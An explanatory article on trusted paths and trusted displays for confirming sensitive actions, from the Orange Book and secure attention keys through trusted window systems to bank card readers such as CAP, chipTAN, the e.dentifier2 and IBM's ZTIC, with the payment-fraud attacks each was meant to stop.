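# Trusted path and trusted display hardware for confirming sensitive actions

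## What problem does a trusted path solve?

A trusted path is a channel between a person and the trusted part of a computer system that other software cannot imitate, read or alter. A trusted display is a screen whose content only trusted code controls while the person decides whether to approve an action. Work on both dates from the 1980s, when designers of military systems wanted users to be certain that a login prompt came from the operating system rather than a program written to collect passwords. Banks later handed out card readers with small screens, and makers of phones, security keys and cryptocurrency wallets have since tried other approaches to the same problem.

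A trusted path is needed because most people approve important actions on a host, meaning a general-purpose computer or phone that also runs a lot of other software. Suppose a user opens a banking site to send 500 euros to Anna. Malware on the host changes the order to 5,000 euros for another account, while the screen still shows 500 euros and Anna's name. The user checks the screen and presses "confirm". The bank receives a well-formed order from a customer who has logged in properly, and pays. Encryption between the browser and the bank does not prevent this, because the malware changes the order before the browser encrypts it.

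In 1996, *Smart Cards in Hostile Environments*, by Gobioff, Smith and colleagues, described a dishonest merchant whose terminal displays $10 for a watch battery while it asks the customer's smart card for $1,000, the price of a gold watch. Even if the card can't be broken open and its cryptography is sound, it has no screen, so the customer learns the price only from the merchant's machine. The paper concluded that this attack can be prevented only if the customer has some way to see the amount the card itself has received.

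### What other software on the host can do

Langweg and Kristiansen explain in *Extending the Trusted Path in Client-Server Interaction* that on Windows XP machines of the mid-2000s, any program on a shared desktop, including malware, could copy and alter the contents of other windows. It could also send other programs messages that looked like keystrokes and clicks. Microsoft had designed the desktop assuming that programs would cooperate. The next version, Windows Vista, stopped programs with low privileges from sending such messages to programs with higher privileges.

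Phones isolate apps from one another more strictly, but Android makes a large exception for accessibility services. These are meant to help people who cannot easily use a touchscreen, and they let one app read another's windows, tap in them and enter text. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026), a paper on human approval of AI agents' actions, therefore classifies an ordinary touchscreen as untrusted input when the attacker controls the host.

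Thieves already use this exception, much as in the Anna example. Zimperium's *PixRevolution* (2026) describes an Android trojan built around PIX, the instant payment system of Brazil's central bank. The victim installs it from a fake app-store page and, following its instructions, switches on an accessibility service. The trojan can then read the text in every app and stream the screen to a remote operator, who may be a person or an AI agent. Once the victim has typed in a payee, the operator sends the trojan a different one. A "please wait" message fills the screen for a few seconds while the trojan overwrites the payee, finds the confirmation button and simulates a tap. The victim then sees the usual notice of a completed transfer, which PIX offers no way to reverse. Zimperium sells mobile security software, worked from 14 samples and gives no count of victims, so its account is good evidence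 of how the theft works but not of how common it is. On PCs, Trend Micro found a similar kit aimed at 16 Brazilian financial institutions, with live screen streaming, remote input control, fake overlays and a component for tampering with payments.

Langweg and Kristiansen note that cryptographic protocols can authenticate the programs at the two ends of a connection to each other, but do not secure the link between the screen and the user. The user does not know which program drew a window or which one will receive the typing, and the program cannot determine whether the user saw its output or whether a human produced its input.

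### How much has to work correctly

Whatever draws the prompt and collects the answer has to work as intended. The hardware and software on which a system's security depends are called its trusted computing base, or TCB. ATIS's *trusted computing base (TCB)*, a glossary entry from an American telecommunications standards body, defines it as all the protection mechanisms that together enforce a security policy. For a payment in a browser, the TCB includes the browser, the operating system, the drivers and anything that can change them. Together these contain millions of lines of code, and one serious flaw can be enough to compromise the payment.

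A prompt can be made safer than a plain window without new hardware. Langweg and Kristiansen wrote a small program that the bank's server delivers to the browser. It takes over the whole screen through DirectX, Microsoft's graphics interface for games, and plays an animated picture that only the user and the server know, so an impostor's screen would lack it. Ordinary programs could no longer cover or copy the prompt. But the design assumes that Windows is intact and that malware lacks administrator rights, so malware that has taken over the operating system defeats it.

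*IntegriScreen* (2020), a proposal for monitoring what users enter on compromised computers, describes two ways to reduce the trusted computing base (TCB): using a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the main processor isolated from the ordinary operating system, or having the user confirm the details on a separate device. Such devices often contain a secure element, a tamper-resistant chip that stores secret keys and uses them to make digital signatures, which others can check but only the key's holder can produce. Neither a TEE nor a secure element comes with a screen by default. A chip can keep its key secret and still sign a transfer of 5,000 euros to a stranger if the host sends it that order with a valid approval.

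### Five properties

Five properties decide whether a confirmation would have kept the 5,000 euros in the account.

The user must be able to recognise the genuine prompt, because otherwise malware can ignore it, draw its own and collect the answer. The US standards agency NIST therefore excludes any channel that untrusted software could imitate from its current definition, given in its *trusted path* entry, in wording that goes back to the American military's Orange Book of 1985. The agency's more detailed control, reproduced in *SC-11 Trusted Path*, suggests using an area of the screen that other applications cannot reach. Familiar logos and layouts are not enough to identify a genuine prompt. ThreatFabric's *Hirudo*, from October 2026, describes a trojan that tries to replace Indonesian banking apps with modified copies in which the bank's own security checks no longer work. A prompt in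 such a copy can look exactly like the bank's own.

No other software may alter the display. In the Anna example the window belongs to the bank, but malware controls the words inside it.

Other software must not be able to forge the user's input, as the Brazilian trojan did by simulating a tap. The usual defence is an input that software cannot operate, such as a button on a separate device, or a phone's fingerprint sensor when it reports directly to secure hardware.

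Binding ties the approval to one exact action, so a "yes" to paying Anna 500 euros is not valid for any other amount or account. The usual method is to compute the signature over the amount, the account and a number that never repeats, which stops a thief from presenting the same approval twice. European payment law has a similar requirement, called dynamic linking. Keeping the approval secret is less important, because an eavesdropper who copies it cannot use it to make another payment. Gobioff and colleagues distinguish a "private" channel, which outsiders cannot observe, from a "trusted" one, whose origin and freshness the recipient can rely on, and argue that authorising a purchase needs only the trusted kind.

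Finally, a remote party must be able to verify all this. The bank is the relying party, meaning the service that acts on the user's confirmation, and it cannot see the user's desk. It needs attestation, which is signed evidence from hardware about which device or code holds a key. Breckenridge and colleagues treat the channel as insecure if a device has an excellent screen but produces no evidence of it, because the bank cannot tell that device from a program pretending to be one.

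A device can protect the display and the input with few parts, such as a screen of its own and one button. The user types Anna's payment on the infected host, the host passes the order to the device, and the device displays what it received. If the host has changed the amount to 5,000 euros, the user does not press the button. Gobioff and colleagues showed that trusted output plus a single bit of trusted input is as good as a full trusted keyboard, and noted that pulling the card out of the reader can supply that bit. Trusted input plus a single bit of trusted output also works. On a device with a keypad and one light, the user keys in the amount shown on the host's screen, and the light signals whether it matches the order the device holds.

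A trusted button is no use without a trusted display. Breckenridge and colleagues point out that a button press shows that the person agreed, but not which message they agreed to. If malware controls the display, it can show a payment of 500 euros while the device holds one for 5,000, and the user's genuine press then approves the theft.

The requirement that a signature cover exactly what the signer was shown is called "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS). Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?* credits the phrase to the company's founder Peter Landrock and its technology chief Torben Pedersen, in 1998. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, call the statement "intrinsically wrong", because nobody sees the bits that they sign, only one possible representation of them. A German reads "5.000" as five thousand and an American reads it as five, even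 if the bits are the same and the screen is uncompromised. The objection is serious for long contracts with fonts and attachments, but manageable for a payment if the bank and the device agree on a short fixed format for the amount, the currency and the account number.

### What the simple remedies supply

Banks and websites have tried several cheaper remedies for fraud. The table compares four common ones on the five properties, assuming malware controls the host.

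| Remedy | Genuine prompt recognisable | Display unaltered | Input unforgeable | Bound to one action | Verifiable by the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password | No | No | No | No | Only that somebody supplied the right password |
| One-time code | No | No | No | No, unless the bank derives it from amount and payee | Only that somebody had the code |
| Touch on a security key | No | No | Yes | To the request that the key received, which the user cannot see | That a genuine key signed after a touch |
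| Separate device with a screen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signs exactly what it shows | Yes, if it can attest to its key |

A password does not protect the user on an infected host, because malware can record it as the user types and use it again. One-time codes, sent by text message or generated by an app, expire, but that does not help the user who is paying Anna. The user types a fresh, correct code, and the malware submits it with the altered order. If the code arrives on the infected device, the malware may not need the user at all. *New Android malware uses AI to steal bank logins and PINs* (Arntz, 2026) describes a trojan that takes bank logins, authentication codes and the PIN that unlocks the phone.

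A security key is a small device that signs a website's request when its owner touches it. Software on the host cannot supply that touch, so the key is an improvement, and it may be all one needs for logging in. For payments, it leaves a gap because it doesn't show the owner what they are signing. A compromised host can display "touch your key to pay Anna 500 euros" while sending the key the bank's request for 5,000. The key's light blinks the same way for either amount, so the owner touches it and approves the larger payment.

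Only the separate device with a screen can supply all five, and only if the screen shows the amount and the account, the signature covers both, and the bank can check the key's history. Breckenridge and colleagues note that some devices can attest to the keys they generate while ordinary cryptocurrency wallets cannot, and that the owner may still be able to copy out a key that has a valid attestation. Software on the host could then sign with the copy without showing the user anything. Malware on the host can also block a payment by discarding the device's messages, which delays the user but loses them no money.

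### Presence, identity, content and intent

Much confusion about these products comes from treating presence, identity, content and intent as a single claim. A touch on a security key is a presence check, which proves that a person touched the device but not what that person was shown. A password, PIN or fingerprint is evidence of identity, meaning which person it was. Content is the exact action shown to that person for approval, and intent is what the person wanted to happen.

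In the Anna example, the bank may have excellent evidence of presence and identity, but the theft succeeds because the bank has no evidence of content. Pape (2026) states in *U.S. bank apps are now top target for malware* that a valid login no longer proves that the customer authorised the transfer. A bank can also have evidence of content without evidence of identity. Gobioff and colleagues acknowledge that their screen-and-button argument assumes that whoever holds the card is its rightful owner, so a thief who steals the device sees accurate content and approves it. This is why bank devices commonly ask for a PIN as well.

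Intent is the hardest of the four, and no signature contains it. Suppose the user copied Anna's account number from an email in which the malware had already replaced it with the thief's. The trusted display correctly shows the thief's number, which matches the email, so the user approves. The comparison protects the user only if the number they check against is correct, so that number should come from somewhere the malware cannot reach, such as a letter or a phone call to Anna. A caller posing as the bank's fraud department can also talk a customer into approving a transfer whose details are all shown correctly.

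Even a perfect trusted path cannot ensure that people read what they approve. Breckenridge and colleagues do not model whether people examine requests or merely rubber-stamp them, which is reasonable in a paper about protocols. *IntegriScreen* cites the risk of habituation, the fall in attention after repeated exposure to the same prompt, as one reason to look for an alternative to confirmation devices. Someone who has approved forty correct payments on a card reader may well approve the forty-first without checking the amount. If that payment sends 5,000 euros to a stranger, the bank will have strong evidence that the customer approved it, and the customer will have a harder time disputing it than if there had been no device.

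## How did early secure systems let users reach the genuine operating system?

In the 1980s, several people shared the terminals of a multi-user computer, and any of them could run programs there. One of them could start a program that clears the screen, prints the usual login prompt and waits. When the next user types a name and password, the program stores both, prints "login incorrect" and ends. The real prompt then appears, and the victim assumes a typing mistake. The attack requires no flaw in the operating system, because an ordinary program can write to the terminal it runs on and read what the user types there.

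*Trusted path mechanism for an operating system*, an IBM patent (Johri and Luckenbaugh, 1990), also considers the end of a session, when a hostile program could keep the session going after the user believes they have logged out. Users cannot detect either attack by looking closely at the screen, because a copy can match the original character for character. So designers gave users an action to perform that only the genuine system could respond to.

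### The requirement in the Orange Book

The Orange Book, nicknamed for its cover, is a set of American military criteria for grading the security of computer systems. A centre at the National Security Agency published it in 1983, and the Department of Defense (1985) made it mandatory for its own agencies two years later. The grades run from D, for systems that meet the requirements of no higher grade, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. In the C grades, users decide who else may read their files. From B1 upwards, the system also attaches labels such as "secret" to files and users, and enforces access rules based on them that users cannot override. A1 also requires a formally verified design.

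*Orange Book Parts I and II* first requires a trusted path at B2, where the TCB must support one "for initial login and authentication" that only the user may start. B3 requires the path whenever a positive connection between the TCB and the user is needed, such as at login or a change of security level. At B3 the TCB may also start the exchange, and the path must be "logically isolated and unmistakably distinguishable from other paths".

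The extra condition makes sense when the system can start the communication. A B2 user knows the path is genuine because they opened it. A B3 user may see a prompt they did not ask for, so they need another way to recognise that it is genuine. Neither class prescribes a method, key or screen layout.

### From keystroke to trusted shell

The usual answer was a secure attention key, a key or key combination that only the TCB can intercept. Johri and Luckenbaugh describe what happens on a Unix-like system after the user presses it:

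1. The keyboard driver, a part of the operating system that handles keystrokes before any application receives them, recognises the combination. If it consists of several keystrokes, the driver can hold back the first until the rest arrive or a time limit passes, so that no program can react to half a combination.
2. The system kills every program in the group attached to the terminal.
3. It withdraws all other programs' permission to use the terminal, and deletes the records through which a program that had already opened it could go on reading.
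4. The system's trusted first process, called init, takes over the terminal and starts a new process there.
5. The new process runs a fresh login prompt if nobody had logged in. Otherwise it runs a trusted shell, a command interpreter that IBM's *Trusted path, trusted shell, and Secure Attention Key* describes as running only programs that have passed security checks.

The third step catches programs that had opened the terminal but were not in the group that the system kills. In the patent's example, a user is running a spreadsheet and a database program that has a Trojan horse attached. Pressing the key kills all of them, including the harmless spreadsheet.

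On AIX, IBM's version of Unix, users can check whether a login screen is genuine by pressing Ctrl-X and then Ctrl-R. According to IBM's *Using the Secure Attention Key*, a new login screen means that the path is secure. If a trusted shell appears instead, the first login screen was an unauthorised program, and the user should find out who is using the terminal and log off. The test works because a fake login screen has to run inside somebody's session, so the system treats the terminal as logged in and responds with a shell.

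Linux has a simpler secure attention key. Morton (2001), in *Linux Secure Attention Key (SAK) handling*, suggests Ctrl+Alt+Pause, because Ctrl+Alt+Del already restarts the machine. The combination kills every program that has the console open, including the graphical display, which then restarts. Only the administrator may redefine it. In 2001 it also killed background services that kept the console open by mistake, and Morton advised users to complain to their Linux distributor. Morton reports that it is said not to be the "true" key that C2 systems must have, but does not know why. The Orange Book does not require such a key at C2.

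Windows NT switched the screen instead of killing programs. Winlogon, the component that manages logins, registers Ctrl+Alt+Del when it starts, before any other program can claim it, as Microsoft's *Initializing Winlogon* explains. Winlogon also creates three desktops (separate screens with their own windows), one each for itself, the user's applications and the screen saver. When the user presses the keys, Windows notifies Winlogon, which switches the display to its own desktop. A fake login window on the application desktop keeps running but disappears from view. According to Microsoft's *Responsibilities of Winlogon*, Winlogon gives the logged-in user full access only to the application desktop.

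Switching to a protected desktop disrupts the user little, whereas the Unix method can lose unsaved work, such as a spreadsheet. Switching therefore suits a system that must interrupt the user often. Later versions of Windows also show their request for administrator approval on a protected desktop.

### What the key leaves open

A secure attention key protects only people who press it. A fake login screen can leave out the instruction to press Ctrl+Alt+Del and just ask for the password. Morton says that users "need to be taught" to use the key before logging in. Windows also lets administrators drop the requirement. Microsoft's *Interactive logon* says this option was meant for people with physical impairments and warns that it exposes passwords to fake sign-in windows. Microsoft lists the key as required by default on client computers, but the policy text in Tenable's *Interactive logon*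 says that stand-alone machines do not require it. According to Microsoft's *How does Windows decide what instructions to provide for unlocking the PC?* (2022), some devices without a keyboard use the power and volume-down buttons instead, so a user who changes machines may have to learn a new combination.

The key also depends on an intact operating system. Malware that has taken over the keyboard driver can ignore the combination or draw its own response to it. An administrator can also disable the key for a particular user with a setting listed in IBM's *tsm Command*. On a remote connection, the key cleans up only the local end by killing the connection program, so AIX provides a separate remote key.

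Above all, the key does not protect what the user does afterwards. Someone who has logged in through the genuine Windows screen can still lose Anna's 500 euros to malware in the browser, because the browser is an ordinary program on the application desktop. AIX comes closer to protecting individual actions. IBM advises users to press the key before changing a password or gaining administrator rights, so that a trusted program carries out the command. But this works only for the few commands available in the trusted shell. Pressing the key also kills the user's other programs, so people would soon stop using it if they had to press it before each payment.

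### Who owns this window?

A secure attention key clears or replaces the screen, but someone with a dozen windows open needs to know which program owns each one without stopping work. Ordinary window systems are poorly suited to this because, like the Windows XP desktop, they assume that programs will cooperate. *Design of the EROS Trusted Window System* (Shapiro, Vanderburgh and colleagues, 2004) traces this assumption to the Xerox Alto, an early research computer. In the X Window System used on Unix, a program can request the clipboard's contents, and the system cannot tell whether the user chose to paste.

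In the late 1980s, developers tried to adapt these systems for people who handled material of several classifications on one screen, producing machines called compartmented-mode workstations. MITRE, a government-funded research organisation, wrote the requirements, and the contractor TRW built Trusted X to meet them. Each window carried a security label, much as B1 already required on printed pages. Sun's later Trusted Solaris also kept a stripe on the screen that ordinary windows could not cover.

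Labels on windows have two weaknesses. First, a "secret" program can imitate the password prompt of another "secret" program without breaking any rule about classified information. Shapiro and colleagues argue that the designers of these workstations gave almost no thought to hostile programs within a single classification. Second, a program can forge a label by drawing a smaller window, complete with border and label, inside its own. Dimming the inactive windows does not prevent this, because the program can dim the rest of its own window to match.

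The window system that Shapiro and colleagues wrote for EROS, a research operating system, draws the window borders itself. It gives the active window a bright border and dims the others. A malicious program can paint a second bright border inside its window, but cannot remove the genuine one around it. The system also reserves a band at the bottom of the display for labels. When one of a few trusted programs asks for a password, the window system covers all other windows with a red tint and marks the band distinctively. Applications cannot choose the font in title bars, because a font with altered letter shapes could make a title read as something else.

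Their approach also reduces the need for trusted prompts. A "save as" box needs none, because only the genuine box has the right to access the user's files, so an attacker gains nothing by imitating it. For copying and pasting with the mouse, an application marks the areas of its "cut" and "paste" buttons. The system acts only after a click in one of those areas, and only if a special cursor has been visible long enough for the user to notice it.

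The prototype took fewer than 4,500 lines of code, about a tenth of the size of Trusted X. Much of the saving came from making applications draw their own contents, so that the trusted part only copies finished images to the screen. A hostile program could still exhaust the prototype's memory by opening windows, and the rules for classified data were not yet in place. The only usability test was a drawing by a four-year-old, which the paper calls inconclusive. Experiments are needed to find out whether adults notice coloured borders and labels.

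Nitpicker, which Norman Feske and Christian Helmuth presented in 2005, reduced the trusted code further, to about 1,500 lines. It can label windows with their owners and dim inactive ones, and it lets ordinary X applications run alongside protected ones. Qubes OS, a desktop system for security-conscious users, puts groups of applications in separate virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. The user gives each machine a colour, and a privileged virtual machine draws a border in that colour around that machine's windows.

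| System | How it marks ownership | Reserved screen area | Size of trusted window code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted X and similar workstations | Classification labels on windows | A stripe in Trusted Solaris | About ten times that of EROS |
| EROS | Bright border on the active window, others dimmed; red tint during trusted prompts | Band at the bottom | Under 4,500 lines |
| Nitpicker | Labels and dimming | A strip that names the active window's owner | About 1,500 lines |
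| Qubes OS | Border in the colour of the virtual machine | The borders themselves | Much larger, since a full Linux display system draws them |

All four help a user recognise where a window comes from. But malware inside the Qubes virtual machine that a user keeps for banking can still alter a payment, and the window's border will have the right colour. Using that virtual machine only for banking reduces the risk, but its browser is still a large program that can have flaws.

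### Why the grades disappeared

Few products ever had to meet the Orange Book's trusted path requirement, which began at B2. Manufacturers were expected to pass at C2, add labels to reach B1, and then build systems for B2 and above. The yearly counts in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) add up to 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998. Only 15 were at B2 or higher, and some of those were new versions of products that had already passed.

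Lipner, who reviewed the Orange Book before its publication, blames weak demand. Commercial customers had no use for classification labels, and the government was too small a market to change what manufacturers built. Digital Equipment cancelled the evaluation of a highly secure system in 1990 for lack of buyers. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system, then gave it to a consulting company instead of continuing to sell it. The evaluation centre set a lower target with the slogan "C2 by '92", backed by a rule that agencies handling national security information must use C2 systems. The number of evaluated products rose, but C2 does not require a trusted path.

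In his memoir *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Schaefer, the centre's former chief scientist, puts more of the blame on the evaluations. The criteria were full of ambiguous terms, and evaluators treated each ruling on them as a precedent. A ruling could take weeks or years and tended to add a requirement, so manufacturers could not know what they had to build. Some cancelled products because the hardware had become obsolete in the meantime. Users found the finished systems confusing, and Schaefer could not persuade the centre's director to use one.

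The two explanations are compatible, since a slow and unpredictable evaluation is hardest to justify when few customers are waiting. Neither author lists the trusted path as a cause of the decline, so the decline is not evidence that it was a bad idea. They disagree about the criteria as a whole. Schaefer still prefers a short scale of fixed grades to the evaluation systems that followed, while Lipner concludes that the criteria did more harm than good.

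The Common Criteria, an international scheme, replaced the Orange Book in 1999, but products evaluated under it fared no better under attack than others. In 2014 its American branch decided that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost, and limited itself to testing specific features.

The secure attention key has outlasted the security grades. Windows NT 4.0 had one when it passed at C2 in December 1999, although that class did not require it. Linux documentation still describes its key, and Tenable's *2.3.7.1 Ensure 'Interactive logon*, a check for Windows security settings, recommends making users press Ctrl+Alt+Del before they log in. By 2014, Lipner could find only one high-grade system still on sale, a descendant of Honeywell's SCOMP.

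## What did bank card readers with their own screens protect, and where did they fail?

A secure attention key cannot protect a payment made in a browser, and banks did not control their customers' operating systems. In the 2000s, several European banks instead began giving customers a separate card reader about the size of a pocket calculator, with a keypad and a small screen that software on the customer's PC does not control.

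Banks introduced card readers in response to fraud. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2009), in *Optimised to Fail*, put British losses from online banking fraud at £21.4 million for the first half of 2008, 185% more than a year earlier. Before the readers, German banks had tried printed lists of one-time codes, called TANs, and later numbered the codes so that they could demand a particular one for each payment. RedTeam Pentesting, a German security-testing firm, showed in 2005 that malware could attach the demanded code to a different payment, according to its *Man-in-the-Middle-Angriffe auf das chipTAN comfort-Verfahren im Online-Banking* (2009). Criminals were doing this by 2008 at the latest.

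A device with its own screen can show customers which payment the bank has received, which a paper list of codes cannot do. Drimer and colleagues estimate that a device with a trustworthy display, a trusted path for approval and tamper-resistant storage for the signing key typically cost $100 or more at the time. British banks wanted something cheaper because they gave their readers away.

### Reader classes

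According to the manufacturer REINER SCT, the German industry sorts card readers into security classes based mainly on whether they have their own keypad or display. Conrad, an electronics retailer, describes a class 1 reader as only a contact unit for the chip, so the customer types the PIN on the PC, where malware can record it. A class 2 reader has a keypad that sends the PIN straight to the card, and a class 3 reader adds a display. REINER SCT also lists a class 4 as the most secure.

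Germany's federal information security agency (BSI) has separate categories for readers of the national identity card. Its *Anforderungen an Chipkartenleser mit nPA Unterstützung* (2011) requires a keypad in "standard" readers, and both a keypad and a display of two lines of 16 characters in "comfort" readers. "Basic" readers need neither. These categories do not correspond exactly to the numbered classes. Märkische Bank, for instance, describes one reader with a two-line display as both class 3 and "standard".

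A class 2 reader has a keypad that keeps the PIN from malware. Like a security key, it has no screen to show customers what they are approving. A class 3 reader adds a screen, but is no better if the bank doesn't show the transaction there. Blom, de Koning Gans and colleagues (2012), in *Designed to Fail*, found that Sweden's Handelsbanken used the screen only for a progress bar during PIN entry and showed the payment itself only on its web page.

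### The Chip Authentication Program

The Chip Authentication Program (CAP) is a MasterCard specification for producing one-time codes with an ordinary bank card and a cheap reader. Visa's version is called Dynamic Passcode Authentication. MasterCard kept the specification secret, so Drimer and colleagues reconstructed the British variant by recording the traffic between cards and readers and by emulating each in turn. The codes they generated worked on real bank websites.

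The reader has no connection to the PC, and the customer copies digits between the two by hand. A code comes about as follows:

1. The customer inserts the card and types the PIN, which the card checks.
2. The customer types whatever digits the chosen mode requires.
3. The reader starts what looks to the card like a shop payment. It sends the card an amount and a second number, which in a shop would be random.
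4. The card computes a message authentication code, a check value that only a holder of the secret key can produce. The calculation covers both numbers, a counter that goes up with each transaction, and a flag that records whether the PIN was correct.
5. The reader cancels the shop payment, selects some of the bits of the card's reply and displays them as a decimal number. For a NatWest card it keeps 26 bits, 20 of them from the authentication code, so the result has at most eight digits.
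6. The customer types this number into the bank's website. The bank holds the same key, repeats the calculation and compares.

CAP has three modes, which differ only in what goes into the two number fields.

| Mode | What the customer types after the PIN | Amount field | Second number field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Respond | A challenge from the bank's website | 0 | The challenge |
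| Sign | The payee's account number and the amount | The amount | The account number |

Suppose a bank uses respond mode for logging in, and its website issues the challenge 12345678. The card receives an amount of 0 and the number 12345678. It receives the same two values if a customer uses sign mode for a payment of £0 to account 12345678. The calculation doesn't include the mode, so the code for the £0 payment is also a valid answer to the login challenge.

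A fraudster could therefore ask for a seemingly harmless "test payment" of £0 and use the resulting code to log in. Drimer and colleagues considered the risk low at the time, because only the Barclays reader accepted £0 payments and Barclays did not use respond mode. They could not tell whether Barclays had planned this or been lucky. Including the mode in the calculation would fix the problem by making each code valid for only one purpose.

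Criminals have also exploited confusion between logging in and paying, without needing a flaw in the codes. Securelist, a malware research site, describes a trojan that tampered with a bank's page. Before the change, the page told customers that they did not need their card reader to log in.

### How two British banks used it

CAP does not prescribe which mode a bank should use for what, and the two banks that Drimer and colleagues studied made different choices.

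NatWest used only respond mode and did not require a code for logging in. For a payment, the website displayed an eight-digit challenge of four random digits followed by the last four digits of the payee's account number. If Anna's account ended in 3907, the customer might have to type 58213907. The code covered those last four digits but not the amount, so malware could have raised £500 to £5,000 without invalidating it, though the money would still have had to go to an account ending in 3907. Challenges for changes to personal details always ended in 4444, so a challenge with that ending could also be for a payment to an account ending in 4444.

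Barclays used identify mode for logins and sign mode for payments, so its payment codes covered the whole account number and the amount. The card's counter ensured that nobody could use a code twice. But because the bank contributed no random digits, it could not tell whether the customer had generated a code a minute ago or the day before.

Stale codes were a danger because customers used the same card and PIN in shops, where a tampered terminal could generate CAP codes while a customer was paying. The criminals would then need only the customer's online banking details, which they could try to get by phone. NatWest's random four-digit challenge offered some protection, but it had only 10,000 possible values. A thief who collected 100 codes from the card and then requested 100 challenges from the bank would have about a 63% chance of a match.

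Both banks' readers had a screen, but it was of limited use as a trusted display because it could show only what the customer had typed. The reader received nothing from the bank, so it could not reveal that the PC had sent a different order. Typing the payee's account number on the keypad protected the customer, but only if the number came from a source other than the infected PC. The Barclays reader made mistakes more likely by asking for that number with the prompt "REF:".

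The bank could not verify that a genuine reader had produced the code. CAP readers contain no secret, so a PC program with an ordinary card slot can produce the same code. Drimer and colleagues expected customers to want such programs for convenience, which would give malware access to both the card and the PIN. They recommended putting a secret key in each reader.

Their most serious complaint was that the reader puts customers in physical danger by showing whether a PIN is correct. A robber can check a victim's answer on the spot instead of walking them to a cash machine. An older device, the Racal Watchword, produced a wrong code after a wrong PIN. That design would protect customers from robbers but make typing errors harder to notice.

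The paper describes CAP as an improvement on fixed passwords and does not report that criminals were already exploiting most of these flaws. It criticises banks for moving liability to customers at the same time. Barclays raised its transfer limit from £1,000 to £10,000 after it introduced the readers, and banks could often win disputes by stating that a chip and PIN had been used. A CAP code is weak evidence in a dispute because the bank holds the same key as the card and could have computed the code itself, which is not true of a digital signature.

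German banks had already corrected some of these faults in their variant. Its challenge started with a prefix that selected a specific prompt, such as "account number". The device included the prefix when it calculated the code, so a login code could not work as a payment code. Drimer and colleagues also recommended sending the whole transaction to the device by cable or through a pattern on the screen. One of the products they cited came from Cronto, which employed Murdoch part-time.

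### A reader on a USB cable

Customers will copy only a limited number of digits for each payment. Connecting the reader to the PC by cable removes the typing and lets the reader show readable text, but it also lets malware on the PC send commands to the reader.

Blom and colleagues analysed the e.dentifier2, a USB reader from the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. Its manufacturer advertised it as "the most secure sign-what-you-see end-user device ever seen". For each approval, the PC sent the reader a text to display and a number that stayed hidden. For a payment, the text gave the number of transfers and the total amount. The reader combined the text and the hidden number into the value that the card authenticated, so malware on the PC could not show one text and get a code for another. The researchers tried to move part of the text into the hidden number without changing that value, but failed.

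The flaw was that when the customer pressed OK, the reader reported this to the PC and waited for the PC's command before asking the card for a code. Malware could send that command without waiting for the customer. The command also cleared the display, so the payment details were visible for less than a second. The customer still had to type the PIN at the start, but no further action was needed. Blom and colleagues demonstrated this in a real banking session, and the bank confirmed it from its logs.

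The display was accurate and the code was bound to the displayed text, but the customer's approval could be forged. The researchers suspect that the cause was a feature for long transactions. The reader could show several screens of text, and after each one it had to request the next from the PC. Pressing OK could therefore mean either "show me more" or "sign", and only the PC could distinguish the two.

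The display also did not name the payee, so even without this flaw it would have shown the same text for 500 euros to Anna as for 500 euros to a thief.

Changing the PC software could not fix the flaw, because malware could bypass it. The fix required the reader itself to request the code, and only after the customer pressed OK. The supplier developed a new version that ABN AMRO planned to distribute during 2012, but millions of the old readers were already in use. Blom and colleagues argue that ordinary testing would have exposed the flaw. The reader accepted only a handful of message types and had few internal states, so testers could have tried every type in every state. They also recommend that banks publish their protocols for review, as they already do with cryptographic algorithms.

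Germany's Secoder standard for connected readers addresses both weaknesses in principle. REINER SCT's *Secoder* describes a reader that displays the payee's account number and the amount, and uses filter rules to restrict access to the card. The reader can display payment data only if the bank's systems support it.

### Optical chipTAN

Another way to avoid typing is to send the data by light. With chipTAN, which German savings banks were introducing in 2009, the customer enters a payment on the PC and the bank's website shows five bars that flicker between black and white. The customer holds the reader against the screen, where five sensors on its back pick up the data. The reader displays the payee's account number and the amount. After the customer confirms each, the reader generates a code valid only for that payment, which the customer types into the website. The light travels only from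 the PC to the reader, so the PC receives nothing from the reader until the customer types the code.

RedTeam Pentesting tested the system assuming that malware controlled the PC. It found three weaknesses, all concerning which details the reader displayed.

The most serious failure affected batch payments, in which one code approves several transfers. The reader displayed only the total and the number of transfers. Suppose a small firm pays three employees 1,500 euros each. The reader shows 4,500 euros and three transfers, and it would show the same if malware had replaced all three account numbers with the thief's, so even a careful customer could not detect the change.

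Single payments were also vulnerable because the bank accepted a batch of one transfer. Malware could replace Anna's payment with such a batch, which the reader displayed as an amount and a count. It could also change the instructions on the website so the customer expected to check a count instead of an account number.

For European transfers, the reader displayed only six characters of the payee's IBAN, the international account number, which can be up to 34 characters long. The website told the customer which positions in the IBAN to compare. If malware substituted a thief's IBAN, the reader displayed six characters from that one. The intended payee's IBAN very likely contained the same characters somewhere, so the malware could change the website's list to point the customer to their positions there.

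In all three cases, the code was correctly bound to the payment and malware had not altered the reader's display. But the reader showed customers only part of what they were approving, and the instructions for checking it came from the infected PC. This is a failure of "what you see is what you sign", even though the device worked as its designers intended.

RedTeam Pentesting still preferred chipTAN to numbered lists, since malware could not change the amount unnoticed. In the short term, it recommended that banks teach customers what each kind of payment should look like on the reader, which would help with single and European transfers but not with batches. In the long term, it recommended that the reader display all the transaction details. Later hardware has more room for this. The reader in the retailer Bechtle's listing *cyberJack one with stand (white)* has a four-line display that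 shows the whole IBAN. But a fuller display does not help if malware gives customers a false reason to approve what it shows, as Vigilance Security Magazine's *Tatanga attack exposes chipTAN weaknesses* describes.

### Ending the bank's connection in the device

With CAP, the e.dentifier2 and chipTAN, the customer's browser still held the secure connection to the bank. IBM's research laboratory in Zurich moved the customer's end of that connection into ZTIC, a USB device the size of a memory stick with a small display and OK and Cancel buttons (Weigold, Kramp and colleagues, 2008, *The Zurich Trusted Information Channel*).

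ZTIC sets up its own encrypted connection to the bank using TLS, the protocol that normally protects traffic between browsers and websites. The PC relays the encrypted data but cannot read or change it. The customer uses the bank's website in the browser as usual, while the device examines the traffic passing through it. When it detects a transfer, it holds the order back, displays the important details and sends the order on only if the customer presses OK, so the customer has no code to copy.

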